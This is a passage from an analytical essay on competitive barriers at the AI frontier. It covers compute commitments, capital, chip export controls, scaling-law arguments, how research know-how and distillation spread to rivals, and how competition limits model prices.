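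Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how much a single developer can spend on computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, and another $2.4 billion on serving customers. The $9.7 billion is more likely to be the total, because *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for all of the company's compute in the second quarter. Both accounts can be right only if Anthropic spent more in the first quarter, when its revenue was less than half as large. Even as a total, $9.7 billion is well above the hundreds of millions of dollars that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as the cost of building one leading system.

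The company's promises of future spending are much larger. In its prospectus of 26 October, it disclosed that it had committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and to as much as $750 billion with chip leases included, according to Kahn. Forlini put the total from the same document at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) put it at roughly $800 billion, presumably because they counted different contracts. The total was about $895.4 billion in an amended filing of 2 November (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026) and $900.9 billion in another amendment eight days later (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

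About $70.7 billion of these commitments is due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate it would earn $68 billion in a year, less than the next year's commitments. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand in October, so it could pay for a while, but it could not meet the later commitments without a great deal of growth.

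Very little of this money buys buildings or chips outright. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, while signing $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started by the end of June (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies build the data centers, and Anthropic's promise to pay rent allows them to finance the construction. A new developer would therefore need credit even more than cash. It would have to persuade landlords and lenders that it will still have customers many years from now.

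A new entrant would also need to start early. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which, according to its filing, cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones. Rijo reports that this expense and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss. A late entrant would have to pay the higher price for all its compute or wait years for cheaper capacity.

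Developers that order computing power early are betting on future demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that ordering too little could send customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave the company unable to pay. He plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what he thinks might happen. A developer less sure of its sales would have to order less, leaving it with less compute if demand turned out to be high.

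The need for capital protects Anthropic from a start-up with $1 billion, but Anthropic doesn't control this barrier, because it runs on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies are its main suppliers, and also its investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first and learn about its strategy from its orders. To depend on them less, it has begun leasing data centers that partners will build and run for it, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years.

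### Companies that got in and companies that gave up

Heavy spending can help a company reach the frontier but does not guarantee that it will stay there. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years it had built Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and its Grok 3 had topped the rankings on Arena. Yet in April 2026, its Grok 4.3 Beta was only at a level that a rival had reached at least eight months earlier.

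xAI fell behind even though it had enough chips. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, disclosed that it would rent Colossus and a second cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although inter.capital, an investor blog, notes that either side can leave at 90 days' notice. By October, the deals between the two companies covered up to $120.5 billion of computing, according to Forlini. SpaceX presumably judged that Anthropic's rent was worth more than anything xAI could do with the chips. xAI had recovered somewhat by September, when Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth among developers, but its history shows that a company can spend enough to reach the frontier and still fail to keep up.

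Meta's return took longer and also depended on spending money to recruit people. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in spring 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data firm Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was four months behind. By early September 2026, Meta had risen to third on Artificial Analysis's list. It then released Muse Wonder on 12 October, calling it the next step on its "scaling ladder" (*Muse Wonder*, 2026).

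Bell (2026), in *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, reports Meta's own assessment. Meta claims the best results specifically for agents that carry out personal and professional tasks. A company's claim about its own results on one kind of task is weaker evidence than an outside measurement of overall ability, but it fits Meta's rise over the summer. Meta's spending did get it back into contention, though this took about 18 months and a good deal of hiring. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of computing power, has been less successful, at least with open-weight models. Its Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at its release in December 2026.

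Inflection AI stopped training frontier models despite raising $1.3 billion in June 2023, then an enormous sum for a start-up. It had planned a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff and paid it a reported $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Later that year, Inflection's new chief executive said the company would no longer compete to build the next generation of models. The $1.3 billion would cover about one month of the rent that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026.

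In January 2025, Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who founded the Beijing company 01.AI, said it would stop training very large models and concentrate on smaller ones and on applications. Part of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Mertens and colleagues estimate that 01.AI gets about ten times as much from its compute as DeepSeek does, so inefficiency does not seem to have been the reason. DeepSeek, which had the backing of the hedge fund High-Flyer, continued to train very large models.

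These examples are a biased sample, because people remember spectacular successes and failures, but the pattern is still fairly clear. No company has stayed near the frontier on a small budget, and some with very large budgets have fallen behind.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025, DeepSeek seemed to refute the idea that computing power and capital are barriers to entry. Its reasoning model R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and newspapers reported that the model it was built on, DeepSeek-V3, had cost under $6 million to train. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day as investors asked whether developers still needed so many chips.

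The $5.576 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. According to the report, the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and, because it is based on a rental price, doesn't show the cost of buying the cluster.

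Evans said that DeepSeek had spent around $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the cost of its $5.6 million training run. This appears to be SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate of everything the company had spent on servers. It is too high as the price of a single model, because those servers supported many experiments and other models and remained in use afterwards. But a newcomer hoping to repeat DeepSeek's success would need something like its cluster and its years of experiments before it could do a $5.6 million run. The $1.6 billion figure is therefore the better guide to the barrier to entry, though $5.6 million is closer to what an established developer would spend to train one more model of that size.

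In 2025, DeepSeek showed that a skilled team could reach the second rank for one or two billion dollars, a small sum by the standards of late 2026. Evans took this as proof that anybody with significant capital could build a rival to the best models. It could equally be proof that skill matters, since many companies have $1.6 billion and very few have built anything like DeepSeek-V3.

### Chips that money cannot buy

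DeepSeek used the H800 because it could not legally buy Nvidia's best chip. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules by slowing the exchange of data between chips, but the government banned its export to China a year later. For Chinese developers, the barrier is therefore partly legal, and a larger budget doesn't remove the legal part.

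Chinese companies could get around the rules by renting Nvidia chips in data centers in other countries instead of importing them. A new American rule to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a license for advanced chips that go into data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

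Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, may suffer badly from this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign computing entirely. Longer gaps would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If it released a major model every six months, each 95 days behind the frontier at release, as Kimi K3 was, it would be about six months behind on average. With one release a year, it would be about nine months behind. The lag at release would probably grow as well, because each model would be developed with less compute.

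The forecast assumes a total loss of access, but the rule may not cause that because it creates a licensing system rather than a ban. If it works as intended, it will give defenders more time before the strongest Chinese open-weight models reach any given level of hacking ability. It does much less for a developer that wants to delay a release for testing, because the developer's closest rivals are other American companies, and export rules don't reduce their supply.

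### Whether scale stops paying

Compute is a barrier to entry only as long as having more of it gives a developer a meaningful advantage. Gundlach and colleagues argue that eventually it will not, and that "meek" models trained on small, fixed budgets will come close to the best ones. Their paper and the study of 809 models appear to reach opposite conclusions, though both come from the same research group at MIT and share an author, Neil Thompson.

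Their argument rests on a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. For a training run that uses C operations as well as possible, they take the loss to be

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7, and the small exponent means that improvement slows sharply. Halving the rest of the loss takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Now suppose that a leader and a meek developer each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Better chips multiply what both can do by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply it by another 2.8, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold annually on the same budget. The leader also spends 3.57 times more money each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the gap between their losses is

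1070 × [(3.92^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)].

The gap between the leader and the follower starts at zero and peaks at 0.20 after a little more than three years. It then shrinks, because the leader is approaching the floor and the follower still has easy gains to make. After ten years the leader is spending $336 million to the follower's $1,000, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. After 20 years it is 0.01. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that in the long run no organisation may be able to keep a large advantage just by having more capital.

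The Meek Models paper finds a similar pattern for benchmark scores, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off near a maximum. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that near the top of MMLU-Pro, ten times as much compute raises scores by only about one or two percentage points. The Meek Models paper acknowledges that its real-world evidence is mixed. Models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens did catch up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, but when models were grouped by number of parameters, the gap to the best stayed the same or grew.

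The argument rests on several assumptions that favour the follower. Both developers train on the same kind of data and get all algorithmic progress at the same time, so the leader has no know-how of its own. Their models also learn only to predict human text. Reinforcement learning, which has grown in importance, lets models acquire skills that are not in the text, and the authors say they are unsure whether their conclusions hold for it.

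The equations also imply that a follower can perform almost as well as the leader even as its lag in time grows to decades. A developer whose effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year needs almost two years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. It reaches the leader's ten-year level after more than 19 years, and its lag keeps growing for as long as both trends continue.

Chinese open-weight developers are only months behind the frontier because they spend heavily on computing power. Moonshot trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek owned a very expensive cluster. Their small lag is therefore weak evidence of what a developer with a fixed budget could do.

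In a second paper from the same group, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) accept that the first result depends on how performance is measured. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually goes to zero even if only one keeps raising its spending exponentially, and "mighty" if some gap always remains. They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek. Under mild conditions, a measure with no limit is meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than log(log C), where C is computing power. If performance rises in proportion to log C, for example, the leader's advantage grows every year.

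A model's lead over a rival can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose the leader makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 and the follower on one in 100. On a ten-step task, the leader succeeds 99% of the time and the follower 90%. The longest task that each can complete half of the time is about 693 steps for the leader and 69 for the follower. If both become ten times more reliable, the gap on the ten-step task falls from nine points to less than one, so a customer with only short tasks has little reason to pay for the better model. But the leader can now complete tasks of about 6,900 steps half of the time, and the follower only about 690, so a customer who wants to hand over a month of work will still see a tenfold difference.

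This partly reconciles the two MIT results. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, such as 15% on MMLU-Pro, falls very quickly, while the highest level available at any moment still requires the most compute. Fogelson and colleagues write that where a mighty measure is the relevant one, "investment is a moat". That moat lasts only if the leader's revenue grows fast enough to pay for ever larger investments and its rivals cannot match them. Anthropic's commitments are a bet on the first condition, but the second does not hold because Google can match the leader's investments.

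The danger from an AI capability often depends on whether it passes a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, or reproduce a known software attack, most of the harm is already possible and further improvement adds less. Fogelson and colleagues point out that developers on fixed budgets may eventually cross such thresholds even if they never catch up with the frontier, but that other dangers, such as the number of targets someone can attack at once, may have no upper limit. Gundlach and colleagues call the time before a capability becomes widespread a "governance window", in which a few organisations can study powerful models and design safeguards while regulators have only a few companies to watch. If a careful developer invested more, the window would open earlier and leave more time for that work, but the same few organisations would also have more power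 while it lasted.

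## Research know-how and how it reaches rivals

xAI fell behind with chips to spare, and Google fell behind with far more money than OpenAI, so compute and capital do not fully explain who leads. Part of the explanation is unpublished know-how. How good a moat it makes depends on how much it is worth and how soon rivals get hold of it.

### What developers know that papers leave out

Much of this knowledge is about data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public text collections using published training recipes. They took one collection and one recipe from each year from 2019 to 2025 and tried them in different combinations. At 10^19 operations, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.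 The 2019 collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, dataset builders were scraping the whole web and training a separate model to predict which pages would be useful.

All of that was public, so the experiment shows how valuable data selection can be, but not what any one company knows about it. Patel and Han also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn bad text as well as good.

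Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are simulated settings with tasks and automatic grading. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* describes a disagreement about why these environments have improved so much in two years. Patel appears to give much of the credit to material from human experts, while the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks they improved mostly because developers learned what to build. If Patel is right, a rival can buy similar material from the same suppliers, but if Greenblatt is right, it has to learn the same lessons or hire someone who already has.

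Large training runs also fail in ways that small ones don't. The adjustments to the weights can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, or the chips can run out of memory. Patel and Han think research on models has helped mainly by removing such obstacles, which lets developers use more compute. Measurements of efficiency on small models don't capture this benefit.

A method's settings matter too. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, an old training algorithm, was inherently worse for modern language models than its successor, Adam. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent study that found very little difference once the settings were right. A rival that hears about a method but not its settings may try it, get poor results and give up.

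Published advice can also be wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Developers who followed the earlier advice in the meantime trained models that were too large on too little text. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments.

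Developers run their own experiments, many of which fail and are never published. Through this work, their staff gradually learn which results from small models will hold for large ones. A rival can learn an idea from a short description, but it can acquire this judgement only by using a lot of compute or by hiring people who have it.

### How much better methods are worth

Researchers measure the gain from better methods by how much compute those methods save. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, or nearly threefold each year.

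Ho has since reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, which includes post-training, is a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Published estimates for pre-training have error bars that run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The data are poor, and Ho's own model assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any time, which he now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower as a result. The assumption is a particular problem here because a study that makes it can measure only what the whole field learned, not what one developer knew and another didn't.

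Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern model, replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and for methods the team hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

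They then compared LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The LSTM was the standard neural network for language before 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Extending those trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the Transformer. The Chinchilla correction contributes a further factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that gain, and both give larger gains at larger scale.

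### Why the largest developers gain most

Suppose the avoidable part of a model's loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) with an old method and C^(−β) with a new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α. The gain for a developer that used to spend C is then

gain = k × C^(1 − α/β),

where k is a constant. If α is two-thirds of β, the gain is proportional to the cube root of C. A university group might then be able to match its old results with a fifth of the compute, while a company with 1,000 times the group's budget could match its own with a fiftieth. Both learned the method from the same paper, but it is worth ten times as much to the company.

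Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers far more than small ones. They estimate that at 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. Large developers are also more likely to find such methods, because a change that helps at scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test.

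There are good reasons to be cautious about this. The experiments used tiny models, and Ho, who thinks scale probably does matter, calls the projection across some five orders of magnitude heroic. His 2024 study looked for changes in slope across historical models and found almost none. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their employers were increasing compute and wanted such methods. Developers with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find different methods.

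If the finding holds, know-how and compute each make the other more useful. A leaked method would then be less useful to a rival with fewer chips, and export controls would reduce how much Chinese developers gain from what they learn as well as the size of the models they can train.

### Papers, people and stolen files

Until about 2023, much of the know-how spread because the developers who had it published it. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced the methods behind the ten largest publicly documented language models. Developers had adopted methods from Google (excluding DeepMind) about three times as often as methods from OpenAI. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably the largest training run by then. Google published the Transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which was built on it.

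The leading American companies now publish much less about how they train their best models, and OpenAI has not released a detailed report on the methods behind its latest one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other open-weight developers describe their methods in long technical reports, which OpenAI's staff can read on the day they come out.

People also carry know-how when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Cottier and colleagues estimated that by mid-2023 Anthropic had trained a model with a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and in March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus ranked first on Epoch AI's index. Reaching first place took about three years, during which Anthropic also had to raise money and build an organisation.

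In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its new laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Several recruits had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including Shengjia Zhao, who became the laboratory's chief scientist. Meta released Muse Spark about nine months after announcing the team. The hiring probably helped a great deal, but Meta was also spending heavily on compute, so the recruits alone can't explain its recovery.

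California law makes it easy for employees to join a rival, because the state has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar such moves. Employers can still sue over trade secrets, but the law protects specific confidential information, not an employee's general skill. It is also much easier to prove that someone copied a file than that they remembered which experiments had failed. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI, and a month later it sued OpenAI as well. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because it alleged misconduct by departing employees but not by OpenAI itself.

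Theft can be faster than any of these routes. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files on Google's AI chips and computing systems to a personal account while setting up a company in China. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their technology, but did not reach the systems that held the company's models.

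A thief who steals a developer's research documents still has to build a model from them. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the finished model immediately without knowing how it was trained, but would still need the developer's know-how to make the next one.

### Four months from o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent on each answer, but it kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, along with the model's weights and a paper on how the company made it. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

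DeepSeek already had most of what it needed to build a reasoning model. It had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's o1, and it finished a strong base model, V3, in December. In one experiment, it trained V3 with automatic rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME math competition. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples and further rounds of training.

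OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied copying them deliberately. Those answers may have contributed to V3's ability, but they are unlikely to explain R1-Zero's improvement, which came during reinforcement learning.

The most useful thing DeepSeek learned from OpenAI may have been that the approach behind o1 worked. A company can't keep that secret once it sells the product. Other developers released reasoning models at about the same time as DeepSeek: Alibaba and Google before the end of 2024, and xAI and Anthropic in February 2025. After seeing o1, several well-equipped teams could work out the rest without leaked or stolen information.

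Four months is too short an estimate of how long OpenAI's secret lasted, because OpenAI had the idea well before it had a product. Press reports in November 2023 described an internal project called Q*, which later reports identified as the forerunner of o1. DeepSeek caught up with o1 14 months after those first reports, and by then OpenAI had already surpassed o1 with o3, which it announced in December 2024.

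DeepSeek's paper shared unusually valuable know-how by describing two approaches that its researchers had tried without success, which saved others from having to find out for themselves.

### What distillation can and cannot pass on

Distillation transfers a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it. The student model learns from the original model's answers, so it doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 72.6% of AIME math problems after training on answers from its R1 model and 47.0% after reinforcement learning alone. In an older example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

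The student model must already be good enough to learn from the answers, however, and getting it to that level takes compute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. In one of those papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

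A distiller also has to collect new outputs whenever a better teacher model appears, but it can do so very quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when the company released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Distillers need access, however, and by September 2026 Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5, a powerful model that it does not offer to the general public. Withholding a model therefore also delays this kind of copying.

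Distillation transfers a model's skills but not its safeguards. Anthropic's experiments, described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), suggest that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the British and American tests of Kimi K3 also found that the model was capable and that its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

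### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large distillation campaigns, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

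Its later figures were much higher. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In September it raised Alibaba's count to 151 million for May to July and reported 23 million for Moonshot over the same months. It also counted 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, a daily rate more than three times Moonshot's. Between February and September, it accused seven Chinese developers in total.

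These counts are hard to convert into gains in ability. One long programming task can take many exchanges, and Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary help with its AI research. But Anthropic found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can produce significant improvements.

Moonshot denied distilling Claude to build Kimi K3 and attributed the model's progress to its own architecture, which it said it had already described in public reports. In July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique, and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also defended distillation in an open letter that 77 organisations eventually signed. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some critics called Anthropic hypocritical because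 AI developers routinely train on copyrighted work. Others suspected Anthropic of wanting tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. The White House called industrial-scale distillation a threat in an April memo, and in September the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). But Zhou (2026) points out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put the companies on its trade blacklist or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

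The developers' own measures seem to have had more effect. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%, based on early evidence. The figure refers to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). But many Chinese developers turned to Google's models instead, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. One company's defences have limited value if distilling a rival's model works nearly as well.

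Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says the followers' advances depend on it "in significant part", and a US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

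The average lag of open models, as measured by Epoch AI, rose slightly between 2025 and 2026. The growth in distillation therefore did not visibly shrink the lag, though the lag might have grown more without distillation. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance differs from DeepSeek and Moonshot in too many other ways for a comparison with them to show much about the effect of distillation.

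The October crackdown might have provided a better test. If distillation were the main cause of the followers' progress, their next models should be further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out in November, but Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before the crackdown. Later models' lag will be hard to interpret because the new American chip rule took effect in the same season. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the crackdown and the chip rule as combined pressure, and either could cause a longer lag in 2027.

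### Whether pace can replace secrecy

Those who consider know-how a poor moat argue that it spreads quickly. In *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* ("The greater the capital spending, the shorter the lead"), the Chinese technology writer 心怡 (2026) argues, much as Sernau did, that the industry has almost no secrets. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that a moat built on closed models would be short-lived, but in the same interview he said that DeepSeek's moat was its team, which kept accumulating know-how and could go on innovating.

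Liang's second remark is close to the opposing view, that a leader can stay ahead even if each secret leaks, as long as it keeps finding new ones. Nicolas makes a commercial version of this argument, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic release a model every eight weeks at the median, about half the time that open models need to catch up. In 2023, Hassabis also expected Google to stay ahead by continuing to innovate. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thinks new ideas are becoming more important again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that an age of scaling ended around 2025 and that another age of research is beginning. His own company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview.

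In a simple model, a leader makes r discoveries a month, each reaches a follower D months later, and the follower makes none of its own. After the first D months, the leader stays r × D discoveries ahead, which is a lead of D months. If the leader works twice as fast, it will be ahead by twice as many discoveries but still by D months. A faster pace therefore makes the leader's secrets more valuable, but it can't replace them, because if everything leaks at once, D is zero and the leader has no advantage at any pace.

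Ho's estimates give a rough idea of the value of this know-how. If methods improve tenfold a year and leak after six months, the leader gets 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times, as much from its compute as the follower does. The ends of Ho's range give advantages of 1.4 and 7 times. A rival could offset the 3.2-fold advantage with three or four times the compute. Mertens and colleagues' figures imply a 31-fold efficiency gap between OpenAI and Meta, which would equal 18 months of progress at the same tenfold rate. Either that gap is exaggerated or some know-how leaks much more slowly than the idea behind o1 did.

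Real rivals also make discoveries. Suppose the rival makes b discoveries a month that the leader has not made, and these reach the leader after D months too. Each company is then missing only what the other found in the last D months, and the leader's advantage in months is

lead = D × (a − b) / (a + b).

If the leader makes three discoveries a month (a), the rival makes two (b) and secrets last six months (D), the lead is 1.2 months. If the rival instead publishes everything immediately, the leader gets those discoveries without delay and its lead grows to D × a / (a + b), or 3.6 months. This may partly explain why closed developers are often only weeks apart while open-weight developers are months behind. If secrets lasted ten months, the same discovery rates would give leads of two and six months, close to the measured leads. But the rates are invented, and open-weight developers generally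 also have less compute, so the match is only suggestive.

The model also shows how much a leader would lose by stopping research. Suppose the leader in the example, whose secrets last six months, halts all research for three months. It falls behind the closed rival after two months and stays behind until four months after it resumes. It regains its full lead two months later, if its staff and customers have stayed. Throughout, it remains ahead of the rival that publishes everything. A leader that holds back a finished AI model but continues research loses less know-how, since it keeps making discoveries and distillers have to wait for the release. AI-run research would change these results if it raised the leader's pace much more than its rivals'.

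## Prices, customers and profits

A developer needs money as well as discoveries to stay at the frontier, and much of that money has to come from customers who could buy a rival's model instead. A capability lead can finance the next one only if those customers will pay enough extra for a slightly better model.

### How a rival's model limits the price

A product is a commodity when buyers treat every seller's version as interchangeable and choose by price. Suppose two developers have identical models, and each can serve the whole market at a cost of $1 a task. If one charges $1.50, the other can charge $1.49 and take all the customers, and they keep undercutting each other until both charge $1. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate all profit. What the developers spent on training doesn't stop the price from falling, because they can't get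 that money back by turning down a sale.

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that selling answers from a model comes unusually close to this textbook case. The leading models behave alike, and hundreds of benchmarks let buyers see this. Developers have similar costs and can sell anywhere in the world, whereas railways had local monopolies. Developers can change prices whenever they like, and would find it hard to keep them high by agreement while so many slightly weaker models are on sale. Most business customers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and routing software has made it easy to send those requests to a different model.

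Models do differ in reliability, however, and a better one can charge more. Suppose an open model costs $1 a task and fails 20% of the time, a closed model fails 10% of the time, and each failure costs the customer $10. The open model's true cost is $1 plus an average of $2 in failures, or $3. The closed model causes only $1 in failures, so the customer will pay at most $2 for it. In general,

highest price = open model's price + (difference in failure rates × cost of a failure).

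If the open model's failure rate drops to 12%, the ceiling drops to $1.20, even though the closed model hasn't changed. If the closed developer then releases a model that fails 2% of the time, the ceiling returns to $2. A developer can therefore keep its premium by improving as fast as its followers, but it loses most of the premium if it pauses while they catch up.

The cost of a failure matters even more than the gap in quality. If a failure costs $1,000 instead of $10, the original ceiling rises from $2 to $101. If it costs ten cents, the ceiling is $1.01, and almost nobody has a reason to pay for the better model.

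Developers often can't charge as much as the ceiling allows. If two closed models both fail 10% of the time and cost 50 cents a task to run, competition between them can push the price towards 50 cents, and the open model no longer affects it. Since the best closed developers are often only weeks apart, they probably limit one another's prices more than open models do, at least for difficult work.

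### What falling prices show

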